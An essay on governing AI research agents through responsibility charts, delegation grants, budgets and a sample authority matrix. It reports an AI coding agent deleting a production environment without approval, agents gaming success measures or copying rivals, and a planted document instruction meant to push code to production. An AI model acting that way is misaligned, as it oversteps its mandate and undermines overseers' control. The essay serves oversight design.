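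This definition still works as the number of agents grows. A founder who goes from one coding agent to 20 is still the only anchor. A firm of two engineers has two anchors if each can veto changes in a separate area. The invented group could double its 40 agents without changing who is accountable, although the same six people might no longer keep up.

Law and academic publishing make a similar distinction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it and says it cannot be a legal agent. Yet under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all American states have adopted, two programs can form a contract without any person reviewing it. Software can therefore commit a company to a contract, but the company is liable for it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells researchers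 not to list chatbots as authors because a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work.

### Agents that give accounts of themselves

Cranefield and Oren ask what an AI agent would have to do to take part in accountability itself, rather than how companies hold their staff accountable for AI. The agent would record the options it considered and why it chose one, answer follow-up questions, and point out circumstances beyond its control. It could also demand explanations from other agents. They expect an agent to plan more carefully if it may have to explain itself later, and other agents to learn from its failures.

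In their fictional example, a supply robot working after an earthquake gives way to a rescue robot, meets an obstacle that isn't on its map, and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator reduces the limit to one hour for all robots and sends a drone with the urgent supplies.

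The robot's answer identifies the rule that needs changing, which is a good reason to want agents that can give such answers. But the operator is the one who repairs the damage and changes the rule. The operator also postpones maintenance so the mapping drones can fly more often, and a few days later several of them stop working. Even in this example, the inquiry ends with the operator, who had the power to change the rules. It finds that the operator should have consulted a maintenance technician.

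Sanctions are the weakest part of the proposal. Cranefield and Oren assume that a rational agent will put more effort into goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. A language-model agent may have no interest in avoiding them, and the copy that made a mistake may have finished running before anyone asks about it. Retraining the model would change all its copies, including those that did nothing wrong. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and have not tested whether accountability improves agents' behaviour.

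Some of their ideas would still help a research group decide what to expect from an agent with an R, such as keeping a record of rejected options. Another idea, from work by Baldoni and colleagues that they review, is that an agent would be accountable only for goals it had explicitly accepted, and could state beforehand what resources it needed. If the agent agreed that a given number of GPU-hours was enough and then ran out, the researcher could ask what the estimate was based on.

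### Charts that mark software as accountable

Goujon goes further and makes an agent accountable (A). The chart has 14 activities and ten columns, one of which belongs to a "mediator", an agent that helps other agents negotiate and detects deadlocks, in which each agent is waiting for another. The mediator is both responsible (R) and accountable for detecting deadlocks, and is informed (I) about the other 13 activities.

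One can defend this as honest, since nobody can follow negotiations between agents that take fractions of a second, and a human name in that cell might suggest control that doesn't exist. But Goujon also has one person supervise the mediator and another audit it. If the mediator missed a deadlock and work stopped for a day, the company would question these two people, who could arrange a repair or lose their positions. The row for deadlocks gives the supervisor only an I and the auditor a C. Giving the supervisor the A would show who answers for the mediator without slowing it down. Goujon's model is conceptual and has no data from a company that uses it.

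The HADA chart comes closer to separating the two functions. HADA is a prototype in which agents connect bank staff and customers to a program that decides on loans. Three of its eight rows are especially relevant here:

| Activity | Business manager | Software | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide on an individual loan | A | R | Customer C |
| Approve a new version of the program | A, R | C | Data scientist C, three others I |
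| Create work tickets | C | A, R | Data scientist, auditor and ethics manager C, two others I |

The software decides on each loan, and the business manager is accountable for the decision. The manager doesn't have to see the application first, so the A in RACI here means answering for the result. The manager still has some control, because they must approve each new version of the software.

Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta tested the prototype with scripted scenarios. In one sequence, a data scientist adds applicants' ZIP codes to the program because this reduces the bank's losses, even though ZIP codes correlate strongly with income. A customer complains, an audit manager examines the decision, and an ethics manager removes the ZIP codes. The business manager, who is accountable for the loan decision, is marked only as I (informed) for the audit and the complaint. This is a mistake in the chart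 if accountability includes answering questions. The audit manager should at least consult the person who approved the program.

HADA also gives software an A in the row for work tickets. This task matters even though it looks clerical, because the complaint reaches the ethics manager only if the system passes it on. If the system lost the complaint, no human with an A or an R would have to explain why. A person should hold the A in this row too, and the software can keep the R.

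### The dispute over Kiro

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to name the accountable person afterwards. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that a service customers use to track their AWS costs had been down for 13 hours, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required.

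Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" in the form of misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

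The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if the second incident had no effect on AWS itself, but employees described it to the newspaper as a production outage.

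Amazon has a point about permissions, since an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment by hand. But permissions only explain why the deletion was possible. By the newspaper's account, Kiro also chose to delete the environment, and no second person checked that choice before it took effect.

In a chart that lists the approver separately from the accountable person, Kiro and the engineer who gave it the task would share the R, and the entry for a second approver would be empty. Accountability is harder to assign because "user error" could refer to the engineer, to whoever configured the engineer's access, or to whoever allowed AI tools to inherit such permissions. Amazon named no one, but it made peer review mandatory for production access. This adds an approver but leaves unclear who is accountable if the reviewer also misses a dangerous change.

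The distinction also helps to check retellings of the case. McDaniel writes that AWS blamed the human supervisors who allowed Kiro's code into production, but Amazon, in its statement, blames access controls. McDaniel's version suggests that somebody gave a bad approval, whereas the newspaper's sources say that the changes went ahead without a second approval, so different people would be responsible in each version.

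### Blame without control

A human who is accountable for an agent may have no real control over it and serve only to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", because the human shields the technical system from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. The invented group could plausibly have this problem, since each researcher would answer for almost seven agents, including at night. A researcher who was asleep when an agent deleted a dataset could hardly have stopped it, but might still be reprimanded.

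The company should give the accountable person control or choose someone who has it. Removing the human's name instead would leave nobody to sanction, since the agent cannot be sanctioned in the human's place. Control doesn't require watching every action. For example, HADA's business manager can reject a version of the loan program without reading each application. An accountable researcher should at least be able to withhold a task from agents, tighten their limits and stop them, and have enough time and information to know when to do so.

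Wang and Liu suggest comparing who has authority on paper, whom the software allows to act, and who decides in practice. If these don't match, the group has no valid way to accept a change until it resolves the conflict. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions, and how long they take. Few objections or very quick reviews may mean that reviewers are approving actions without properly checking them. Few objections may also mean that the agents are doing well, so these figures are a reason to examine some cases, not proof of poor review.

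These figures concern approvers. If an accountable person doesn't approve individual actions, the group could instead ask whether that person has ever changed a limit or stopped an agent, and whether the change took effect.

The reply fails if a company makes junior staff accountable for rules they cannot change. An engineer at Amazon could decide what to ask Kiro to do, but probably had no say over whether AI tools inherited their users' permissions. Whoever could change that practice should be accountable for it. In the invented group, researchers could be accountable for the tasks they set, and the head of the group could be accountable for deciding which shared files agents may edit.

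### Consulted

Smith and Erwin recommended few C's because consulting people takes time. Consulting agents is much faster. McDaniel expects that teams will soon be able to ask a "digital twin" of a senior architect's knowledge base instead of waiting 48 hours for the architect. In the invented group, an agent could ask ten others to criticise its plan and have their answers within minutes.

Ten favourable answers may be little better evidence than one if all the agents make the same mistakes. Wang and Liu point out that separate human-agent cells may share models, tools and sources, so their judgments may not be independent. The agents in the April study, all copies of one model, tended towards similar ideas.

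A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes. A share s of them come from blind spots that it has in common with the agent it consults, which misses them all. The adviser also misses a share m of the rest. The number of mistakes that get through is:

100 × [s + (1 − s) × m]

If m is 20% and the agents share no blind spots, 20 mistakes get through. If half the mistakes come from shared blind spots, the number rises to 60. Asking ten such advisers would reduce it to about 50 at best, because none of them would catch the mistakes that come from shared blind spots. Advice from a different model or a person can therefore help more than several further opinions from the same model. A group can look for shared blind spots by having people check a sample of the plans that advisers approved.

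A C can also give people a chance to object to a decision that affects them. In the earthquake story, the technician would probably have warned the operator about postponing maintenance. An agent trained on maintenance records might have known the risk too, but the technician is the one who has to repair the drones. An agent can replace someone who holds a C only for their knowledge, but a person whose work or interests are affected by the decision should keep the C.

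### Informed

People have limited time to read notices. If each of the 40 agents sent all six researchers one notice an hour, every researcher would receive 960 a day. Reading them at ten seconds each would take two hours and 40 minutes.

Agents can take in far more, which makes it practical for Goujon's mediator to have an I in 13 of 14 rows. If every notice in the invented group went to the 39 other agents, they would process 37,440 copies a day. At 300 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per notice and Goujon's assumed price of €18 per million tokens, this would cost about €200 a day. The group could afford that, but it should still ask which agents benefit from the notices.

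Notices can also change agents' behaviour in unwanted ways. In Arcadia's first case, an agent abandoned its own run to copy a competitor. A group that wants its agents to explore different ideas may do better to keep scores private until every agent has tested its own approach.

An agent can combine thousands of updates for people and notify someone when a risk threshold is reached, as McDaniel suggests. Whoever sets the threshold then has some real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, because a researcher who never hears about a failed run cannot stop the next one. A person should therefore be accountable for the threshold, and no agent should filter the notices about its own work.

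## Setting limits: amounts, running totals, sub-delegation and expiry

The chart now shows which agent does the work, who approves it and who is accountable for it, but not how much the agent may do before it needs approval. Dartmouth's matrix sets this limit for its staff in dollars. An AI research agent can also use GPU-hours, read confidential data, copy a trained model or write to people outside the group, and a single dollar amount cannot limit all of these.

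### What a grant contains

An entry in a human matrix has five parts. An agent's entry should also name the resource, set one limit for each action and another for a whole period, and say whether the agent may pass its authority on. That makes eight fields:

(giver, holder, action, resource, limit per action, limit per period, right to sub-delegate, expiry)

| Field | What it settles | Research example |
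|---|---|---|
| Giver | Whose authority the agent is using | A researcher who may spend from the group's compute budget |
| Holder | Which agent may act | One named agent, not every copy of the same model |
| Action | What the agent may do | Start a training run, but not release the trained model |
| Resource | What it may use or change | Public and internal data, but no medical records |
| Limit per action | The most that one action may commit | 50 GPU-hours per run |
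| Limit per period | The most that all its actions together may commit | 1,500 GPU-hours a month |
| Right to sub-delegate | Whether it may pass on part of the grant | May share its hours among helpers, who may not pass them on |
| Expiry | When the grant ends | The end of the experiment, or 31 March at the latest |

The giver matters because nobody can grant more authority than they have. A researcher who is not allowed to read medical records cannot authorize an agent to read them. The holder should be a single agent because, as an O'Reilly article points out, if three agents share an account, their actions all look the same in the logs.

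*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a tuple of seven parts: inputs, outputs, skills, resources, time, success criteria and conditions for ending the work. The tuple describes a job well but has no field for the person whose authority the agent uses. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) ties each agent to that person, its human owner, through a digital credential. In its example, a trading agent's credential allows trades of up to $50,000 for one year.

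Each kind of commitment needs its own unit. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, keep separate amounts for money, paid calls and disclosures, and forbid exchanges between them unless someone has authorised a conversion. Similarly, an agent that saves 100 GPU-hours shouldn't be allowed to send more messages in return.

Amounts don't suit every resource. For data, the grant should list the permitted classes. For model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the limit for copying them out of the group should be zero, so that every such copy needs an approver. Even a limit of one would be useless, since anyone with one copy can make more.

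### Why a limit on each run is not enough

Suppose each of the invented group's 40 agents may start any run of up to 50 GPU-hours without asking. If every agent starts ten such runs a day, together they use:

40 agents × 10 runs × 50 GPU-hours = 20,000 GPU-hours a day

The monthly budget of 60,000 GPU-hours runs out after three days, even though every run stays within its limit. This assumes that the group rents its processors, because the agents would need about 833 of them at once. If the group had a fixed set of 83, one day's runs would take ten days to finish, and the delays would become a problem before the budget ran out.

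Lowering the limit per run doesn't solve the problem. At ten runs a day each, the agents start 12,000 runs a month, so the limit would have to be five GPU-hours. That would rule out larger experiments even when there was money for them. Each agent could also start more than ten runs a day, or split a 200-hour experiment into four pieces.

Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two of four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days. The system had no budget limit, and the team found out when it received a bill for $47,000. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from 21 open-source projects. The most common cause in the wider catalogue of 110 entries is a retry loop, in which an agent repeats a failing step that may cost only a few cents each time. Khan searched specifically for overspending, so the catalogue shows that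 it recurs but can't be used to estimate how often.

### Shared running totals

The group therefore needs a running total that all its agents share. Before a run starts, the software checks whether:

GPU-hours used + GPU-hours reserved for current runs + GPU-hours requested ≤ limit for the period

If the run fits, the software reserves the full amount and replaces it with the actual use when the run ends.

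The check and the reservation have to happen in one step, as *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) also requires. Otherwise two agents could both see that 50 GPU-hours remain, and each start a run that uses all 50. In one of Khan's tests, agents that shared an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 trials. They never overspent when a lock let only one agent at a time check and change the counter.

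A reservation is only reliable if something stops the run when it reaches the reserved amount. Ye and Tan's monitor checked each agent's token use between actions, and in one of 50 trials an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Training runs are easier to control because scheduling software can end them at a set time. A run on eight GPUs, for example, reaches 50 GPU-hours after six and a quarter hours.

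The group could avoid a shared counter by giving each agent a fixed 1,500 GPU-hours a month. But Zhu and Wang point out that a fixed split wastes whatever agents don't use. If ten agents had no work for a month, 15,000 GPU-hours would go unused. Ye and Tan suggest returning unused shares to a common pool and holding back 10% to 15% for surprises, or 6,000 to 9,000 GPU-hours here.

A monthly total prevents overspending, but the agents could still use all of it in three days and sit idle for the rest of the month. A daily limit of 2,000 GPU-hours for the whole group would spread the budget over 30 days. That is enough for 40 full-size runs a day, or one per agent, so the monthly budget could never have covered ten runs per agent every day.

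Running totals also have to include all of an agent's grants. *FactGate* (2026) describes a system that keeps running totals of the data agents have seen. Grants derived from the same original grant share a ledger, but a second original grant to the same party gets its own. In the invented group, two researchers might each give the same agent 1,500 GPU-hours without noticing the other's grant, and the agent could then use 3,000. A total for each agent and another for the group would catch this.

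Some risks can be seen only in the history of an agent's actions, even when there are no amounts to total. For example, an agent with permission to read confidential results and to write to outside collaborators can leak the results by doing both. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative violation, because a monitor can recognise it only by relating the message to what the agent did earlier. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, lists forbidden combinations of actions alongside the permitted resources, actions and data classes. The group could include such a combination in its matrix by reducing an agent's limit for outside messages to zero once the agent has read confidential data.

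### How tight a limit should be

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists 11 characteristics of a task that affect how freely to delegate it: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, subjectivity and contextuality (how much sensitive background the task requires). Under its framework, agents have standing permissions for routine tasks whose effects are easy to undo. For critical tasks that involve sensitive information, an agent gets access only when it needs it and loses it when the task ends, and a human may have to approve the access first.

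The invented group could give a standing grant for small runs on public data, since a bad run wastes at most 50 GPU-hours and the group can delete the result. It could grant access to confidential data for a single task, with the access expiring when the task ends. Verifiability complicates this division. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work that is hard to verify, so even a small run that is easy to undo may produce a false result that nobody catches. They offer no formula for weighing the characteristics, and they haven't tested the framework.

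Tight limits can also make the work worse. Ye and Tan had agents solve 70 programming problems, once with a token limit and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the tighter limits, the agents used 90% fewer tokens and solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on 50 logic puzzles, where a model solved 70% with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86% with 90 seconds and a medium amount of reasoning. A group that starts with low limits should track how often agents reach them, and try raising them to see whether the results improve.

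### Dividing a grant among helpers

Agents often hand parts of their work to helper agents, and this can undo all these limits. Suppose an agent authorized to use 50 GPU-hours gives each of ten helpers the same authorization. The helpers can then use 500 GPU-hours on top of the agent's own 50. If each helper authorizes ten more in the same way, that adds another 5,000.

The agent should instead give its helpers shares of its remaining budget. It could give each of the ten helpers four GPU-hours and keep ten for itself, and the total would still be 50.

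This rule works however long the chain becomes. Let B be an agent's budget, c its own spending, and b₁, b₂ and so on the budgets it gives its helpers. The rule is:

c + b₁ + b₂ + … ≤ B

An agent without helpers can spend at most B. If each helper, together with any helpers of its own, stays within its budget, the agent and all the helpers below it spend at most c + b₁ + b₂ + …, which is no more than B. Repeating this argument from the bottom of the chain to the top shows that the whole chain cannot spend more than the first agent received. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) contains a proof of this kind, which also covers retries and changes of plan because they draw on the same budget.

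Software can apply this rule incorrectly. *Concordat* (2026) describes a programming tool that subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent agent's. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 50 GPU-hours could have given a helper −20 and ended up with 70. The next version fixed this.

Returning unused shares can also go wrong. Zhu and Wang describe a grant for two payments, which a coordinator divides between workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and lets B spend A's share. Then A's payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments under a grant for two. For the same reason, a research group should keep a run's GPU-hours reserved until the scheduling software confirms that the run has ended or can no longer start.

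The right to sub-delegate needs its own conditions. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, limits delegation chains to five levels. It sends every review request to the human at the top, so an agent cannot approve its own helper's request. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent may be good at a task without being able to judge whether another agent can do it. They suggest "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may pass on. For example, an agent could be allowed to edit the shared analysis code but not to let a helper edit it.

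### Narrowing what helpers may do

A grant has to limit both scope and amount. If it only divides the GPU-hours, a helper could use its four on data that the agent itself may not read. Narrow permissions aren't enough either, because Zhu and Wang note that two helpers with the same narrow permission can still both spend the last dollar.

The O'Reilly article, whose author is developing a protocol for delegation chains, calls the gradual widening of access "scope drift". In its example, an agent allowed to read quarterly revenue asks a charting agent for a graph. The charting agent calls an outside service, and the figures leave the company without anyone having decided to share them. Unpublished results could leave a research group in the same way.

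In Muruaga's scheme, a helper gets only the resources, actions and data classes that both its parent's grant and its own role allow, and any prohibition in either one applies. Suppose the parent may train and evaluate models on public and internal data, while the helper's role covers evaluation on internal and confidential data. The helper may then only evaluate models, and only on internal data.

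Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, show how to add chains of agents to the permission systems that companies already use. They distinguish six types of delegation. A full delegation has no restrictions, and the others restrict the scope, the conditions, the length of the chain or the time, or require several people to agree. An agent may open a document only if a valid chain of delegations runs from a person who may open the document to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to.

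In the paper's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets one agent read design documents and another change the code. One of the documents contains a malicious instruction to push the code into production. The reading agent may be fooled by the instruction, but it can't carry it out because it has no access to the code. But if it persuaded the planning agent to pass the instruction on, the coding agent could still act on it within its own grant.

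Ibrahim and Li prove that an agent has access only if there is a human with the same access, a valid chain from that human to the agent, and a valid session. Because this compares the agent with the human at the top of the chain, not with its parent agent, a helper could in principle reach a document that its parent cannot. Ibrahim and Li leave a formal treatment of narrowing access at each delegation for later. Their proof doesn't cover amounts either, so a group would still need running totals.

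Their tests used artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, with up to 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than seven milliseconds, and the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as it did without agents. Checking a chain before every action is therefore practical, but the tests don't show whether people will enter sensible delegations.

### Who answers for a helper's work

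Tomašev and colleagues propose that every agent be accountable for all the work it is given, including the parts it delegates. If A gives B a task and B gives part of it to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed record of the check. If C's mistake harms A, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C.

In a long chain, nobody at the top can check every helper. One proposed safeguard is a "liability firebreak", a point where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent has nothing to lose, so its acceptance would mean little. In the invented group, the agent should therefore stop and ask, and the researcher who set the task should remain accountable for the helpers' work.

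### Expiry and revocation

At OIST, delegations lapse on an employee's last day. Agents have no such day, so an agent's grant must have an end date, set earlier if the model or the project is likely to change soon. A helper agent's grant should never outlast its parent agent's.

The giver may also need to withdraw a grant early, for example if an agent starts copying files it doesn't need. Any authority the agent passed on should end at the same time. In Ibrahim and Li's system, this happens automatically because every check retraces the chain from the human and fails if a link is missing. But if another researcher has also delegated to the agent, that chain may still give it access, so whoever withdraws the grant has to look for other chains too.

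Many systems instead give an agent a token, a digital credential that it presents with each request. The token's contents don't change once it is issued, so a helper might keep using it after the giver has changed their mind, unless the system also checks that the token is still valid. A short expiry limits how long this can continue. Tomašev and colleagues want systems to cancel tokens automatically along the whole delegation chain when they detect suspicious behaviour.

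Expiry and revocation do not undo work that has already begun. If all 40 agents had just started 50-hour runs when the head of the group withdrew their grants, those runs could still use 2,000 GPU-hours, a full day's share of the budget. The matrix should specify whether current runs stop or finish. Stopping them saves GPU-hours but may lose unsaved results. Nobody can reliably recall an email to an outside collaborator, so the group should keep the limit on messages low from the start.

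### What numbers cannot limit

Suppose an agent is training a model to summarise medical reports and decides to score each summary by how many words it shares with a doctor's summary. A summary that leaves out the word "not" would score almost as well as a correct one. Choosing this score uses hardly any GPU-hours, needs no additional data and sends nothing outside the group. Yet the agents could then spend the whole month's 60,000 GPU-hours improving the wrong thing without any run or total exceeding its limit.

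Researchers who design such limits acknowledge that an agent can obey them and still do the wrong thing. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that, under stated conditions, everything an agent does stays within ceilings that users have set, but it does not prove that an action serves the user's intent. Muruaga likewise says that the scheme in *Bounded Agents* cannot stop an agent from making a poor choice within its permissions.

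A grant can still protect the measure of success by letting agents use it but not change it. The entry is then a plain yes or no, and a human has to approve any change, just as humans fixed the measure in both Anthropic studies. Software can block edits to the file that calculates the score, but it is much harder to block smaller choices that distort the results in similar ways, such as reporting the best of 20 runs or ending a comparison as soon as the favoured method is ahead. The grant should therefore require the agent to log every run, including failures, so that a reviewer can see which results the agent left out.

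## A complete matrix for one research group

A research group can combine its decisions, roles and limits in a single table. One model is the Security Autonomy Matrix (2026), a template for cybersecurity teams that give work to AI agents. Each row covers a workflow, such as removing phishing emails from staff mailboxes. The other columns record how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, where a person can approve or undo an action (the gate), what harm remains possible, and which events or date trigger a review of the decision.

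### Classes of action and levels of autonomy

The template divides an agent's actions into five classes, because mistakes are costlier and harder to undo in some than in others. All five have counterparts in research:

| Class | Security example | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search mailboxes | Read experiment logs or medical records |
| Write | Disconnect a computer from the network | Edit a shared script |
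| Send | Email a customer | Email a collaborator or publish code |
| Spend | Use cloud credits | Start a training run |
| Delete | Remove emails for good | Erase a dataset |

An action is a Write if the agent could undo it in the same system without a saved copy, and otherwise a Delete. Ending a running program is a Delete, because nothing can restore what was in its memory. Stopping a training run before it has saved its progress is therefore also a Delete, even if the agent was only tidying up. A backup doesn't turn a Delete into a Write, because the backup may be missing when somebody needs it.

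Each class in a row gets its own level of autonomy. At L0 a person does everything, and at L1 the agent only drafts or recommends. At L2 a person approves each action before the agent takes it. At L3 the agent acts alone within set limits, and people handle the exceptions. At L4 people only audit the agent's work afterwards.

One sample row covers old firewall rules, which control what traffic may enter a network. The agent may read the settings at L4 and switch off rules unused for 90 days at L3. It may permanently delete a rule only at L2, after an engineer agrees. If a cleanup causes an outage, the agent must then ask before switching off any more rules. After two quarters without an outage, the group may let it make some deletions alone. The row expires after six months, and the agent must then ask before every action until someone renews it.

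A research group that borrows these levels should write out what they mean, because other schemes use the same numbers differently. At level 4 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the human is an "approver" whom the agent asks about consequential actions. In *ZGCM-1* (Jiyan He and colleagues, 2026), a report on building a small language model, a level 4 agent plans and runs whole series of experiments towards a goal set by humans. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels of allowed autonomy and expects most real uses to stay within the lowest three. A table can avoid this confusion by naming the approver and the limit in each row instead of a level.

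### Decisions that change no system

All five security classes describe actions an agent takes on or through a computer system. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, also covers who selects the problem and who judges whether a result is new, valid and well enough supported. The security classes don't include these decisions. For example, an agent may declare a hypothesis confirmed by changing just one sentence in a draft it already has permission to edit.

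Such judgments can pass to an agent without anyone noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference (working out causes and effects from data) analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The participants did not know this. They chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

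The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. Both options were defensible, so the participants did not necessarily make worse decisions. But a RACI chart would have shown them as responsible and accountable for all four analytical decisions and the agent as only consulted, even though the agent had much of the real authority.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, can help with these rows. It sets an agent's autonomy by how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the output, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on that kind of task before. If the output is hard to check, the task stays at the lowest level of autonomy however good the AI's record is. This makes sense, because a good record means little if nobody could tell good results from bad ones. If the output is hard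 to check and an error would be serious, the framework restricts the use of AI altogether.

The same difficulty affects the events that reopen a row. A security team can count outages or wrongly disconnected computers, but a research group may not discover a wrong conclusion for a year. This is another reason to include a row for checking how agents got their results.

### The table

The table below is an example for the invented research group, with invented limits, and is not a recommended standard. Pitkäranta and Pitkäranta likewise call their bank's chart just one illustrative configuration, since roles differ between organisations.

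One of the six researchers heads the group as research lead. The security lead works elsewhere in the company. Among the 40 agents, working agents do the research and reviewing agents check it. The reviewing agents use a different model from the working agents, so they are less likely to miss the same errors.

R marks whoever does the work, App an approver, and Acc the accountable person. C means consulted and I means informed. The limit is how far the R holder may go before asking an approver.

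| Decision | Researcher | Research lead | Security lead | Working agent | Reviewing agent | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a question or end a project | R | App, Acc | I | C | – | Ask every time | End of project |
| Fix or change the measure of success | R | App, Acc | – | C | C | Ask every time | End of project |
| Design runs, edit sandbox code, drop ideas | R, Acc | – | – | R | – | Agreed question and measure, own sandbox | End of project |
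| Start a run of up to 500 GPU-hours | App, Acc | – | – | R | – | 50 GPU-hours a run, 1,500 a month per agent, 1,700 a day for all agents | 90 days |
| Start a larger run | R | App, Acc | – | C | C | Ask every time | End of run |
| Change shared code or data | I | Acc | – | R | App | Ask every time | 90 days or new model |
| Delete shared data | App | Acc | I | R | C | Ask every time | 90 days or new model |
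| Read confidential data | Acc | – | App | R | – | Ask once per task | End of task |
| Check how agents got their results | R | Acc | – | C | R | Read logs, change nothing | 90 days or new model |
| Interpret results | R, Acc | C | – | C | C | Use inside the group | End of project |
| Send or release anything outside the group | R | App, Acc | App | C | C | Ask every time | After one release |
| Change this table or the monitoring of agents | C | R, Acc | App | I | I | Ask every time | After one change |

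The matrix has no separate rows for stopping work because they would repeat existing cells. Ending a project involves the same people as choosing one, and dropping an idea involves the same parties as designing a run. If a 90-day grant expires before anyone renews it, the agent may keep working but has to ask before every action covered by that grant's row.

Runs that agents start without asking may use up to 1,700 GPU-hours a day, or 51,000 in a 30-day month. The group reserves the month's remaining 9,000 GPU-hours for runs that need approval.

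### The disputed cells

Reasonable groups could fill several of these cells differently:

| Cell | In the table | A more permissive group | A stricter group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working agent, choosing a question | Advises | Lets it choose within an approved field | Asks its advice only after researchers have listed their own ideas |
| Working agent, measure of success | Advises | Lets it write the measure for the lead to approve | Also hides one test from it |
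| Limit on a run | 50 GPU-hours | Sets only a monthly total | Requires approval for every run |
| Reviewing agent, shared code | Approves alone | Relies on automatic tests | Requires a researcher's approval too |
| Working agent, interpreting results | Advises | Lets it draft the conclusions | Accepts figures from it but no opinions |
| Security lead, changes to the table | Approves | Informs the security lead afterwards | Requires another manager's approval too |

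Letting agents advise on the research question but not choose it fits how people already work with them. Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. *ZGCM-1* reports a similar boundary. Nine contributors rated the autonomy of AI agents in 11 kinds of research and development work, and only one of the 99 ratings was at level 5, where an agent also sets the research objectives.

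The same project gives a reason to keep people in charge of how success is measured. Its team built a benchmark of 2,503 short test items, using language models to draft questions, answers and scoring programs. Researchers decided what each item should test and approved the item. When models refined the benchmark by themselves, they could repeat earlier assumptions or overlook related errors, so the team needed people to settle disagreements and inspect patterns of failure.

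For training runs, the permissive option has more support. The *ZGCM-1* team placed experimentation at level 4, which needs no approval for individual runs. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes a similar arrangement in which a researcher sets the goals, metrics and constraints, then checks in occasionally while an agent works for hours or days. The guide warns that the agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction, especially if the plan is vague. The 50-hour limit ensures that somebody checks a large run before it starts, though an agent could still waste its month on small ones.

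Requiring approval for every run would be a heavy burden. If runs averaged five GPU-hours, the 51,000 GPU-hours would cover 10,200 runs a month, or about 57 requests a day for each of the six researchers. The reviewing agents have no part in this row because scheduling software can compare a request with a limit. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) suggests recording why a task needs an agent instead of something simpler, and this task doesn't need one.

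A group can also compare versions of the table by the share of computing power that agents may use at their own discretion. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies report this amount to governments. In this table, the share is 51,000 of 60,000 GPU-hours, or 85%. A group could halve it without changing the per-run limit.

Practice varies most on shared code. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found safety-critical organisations that let AI complete code only within components people had defined. In another organisation, AI models wrote code and reviewed one another's work, while people controlled the software's overall architecture. The *ZGCM-1* team went further and let agents adjust how its training software loaded data, which substantially sped up training. The invented group lets a reviewing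 agent approve changes because a wrong edit is usually easy to reverse, but requires a person to approve deletions.

The advice on interpreting results carries the most risk, because the specialists in the trial so often adopted the agent's view. The group therefore has the researcher write down a conclusion before reading the agent's. This probably won't prevent deference, since Herdağdelen and colleagues found that an agent's preference made participants 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. But the research lead can see from the first version where the researcher changed position, and ask why.

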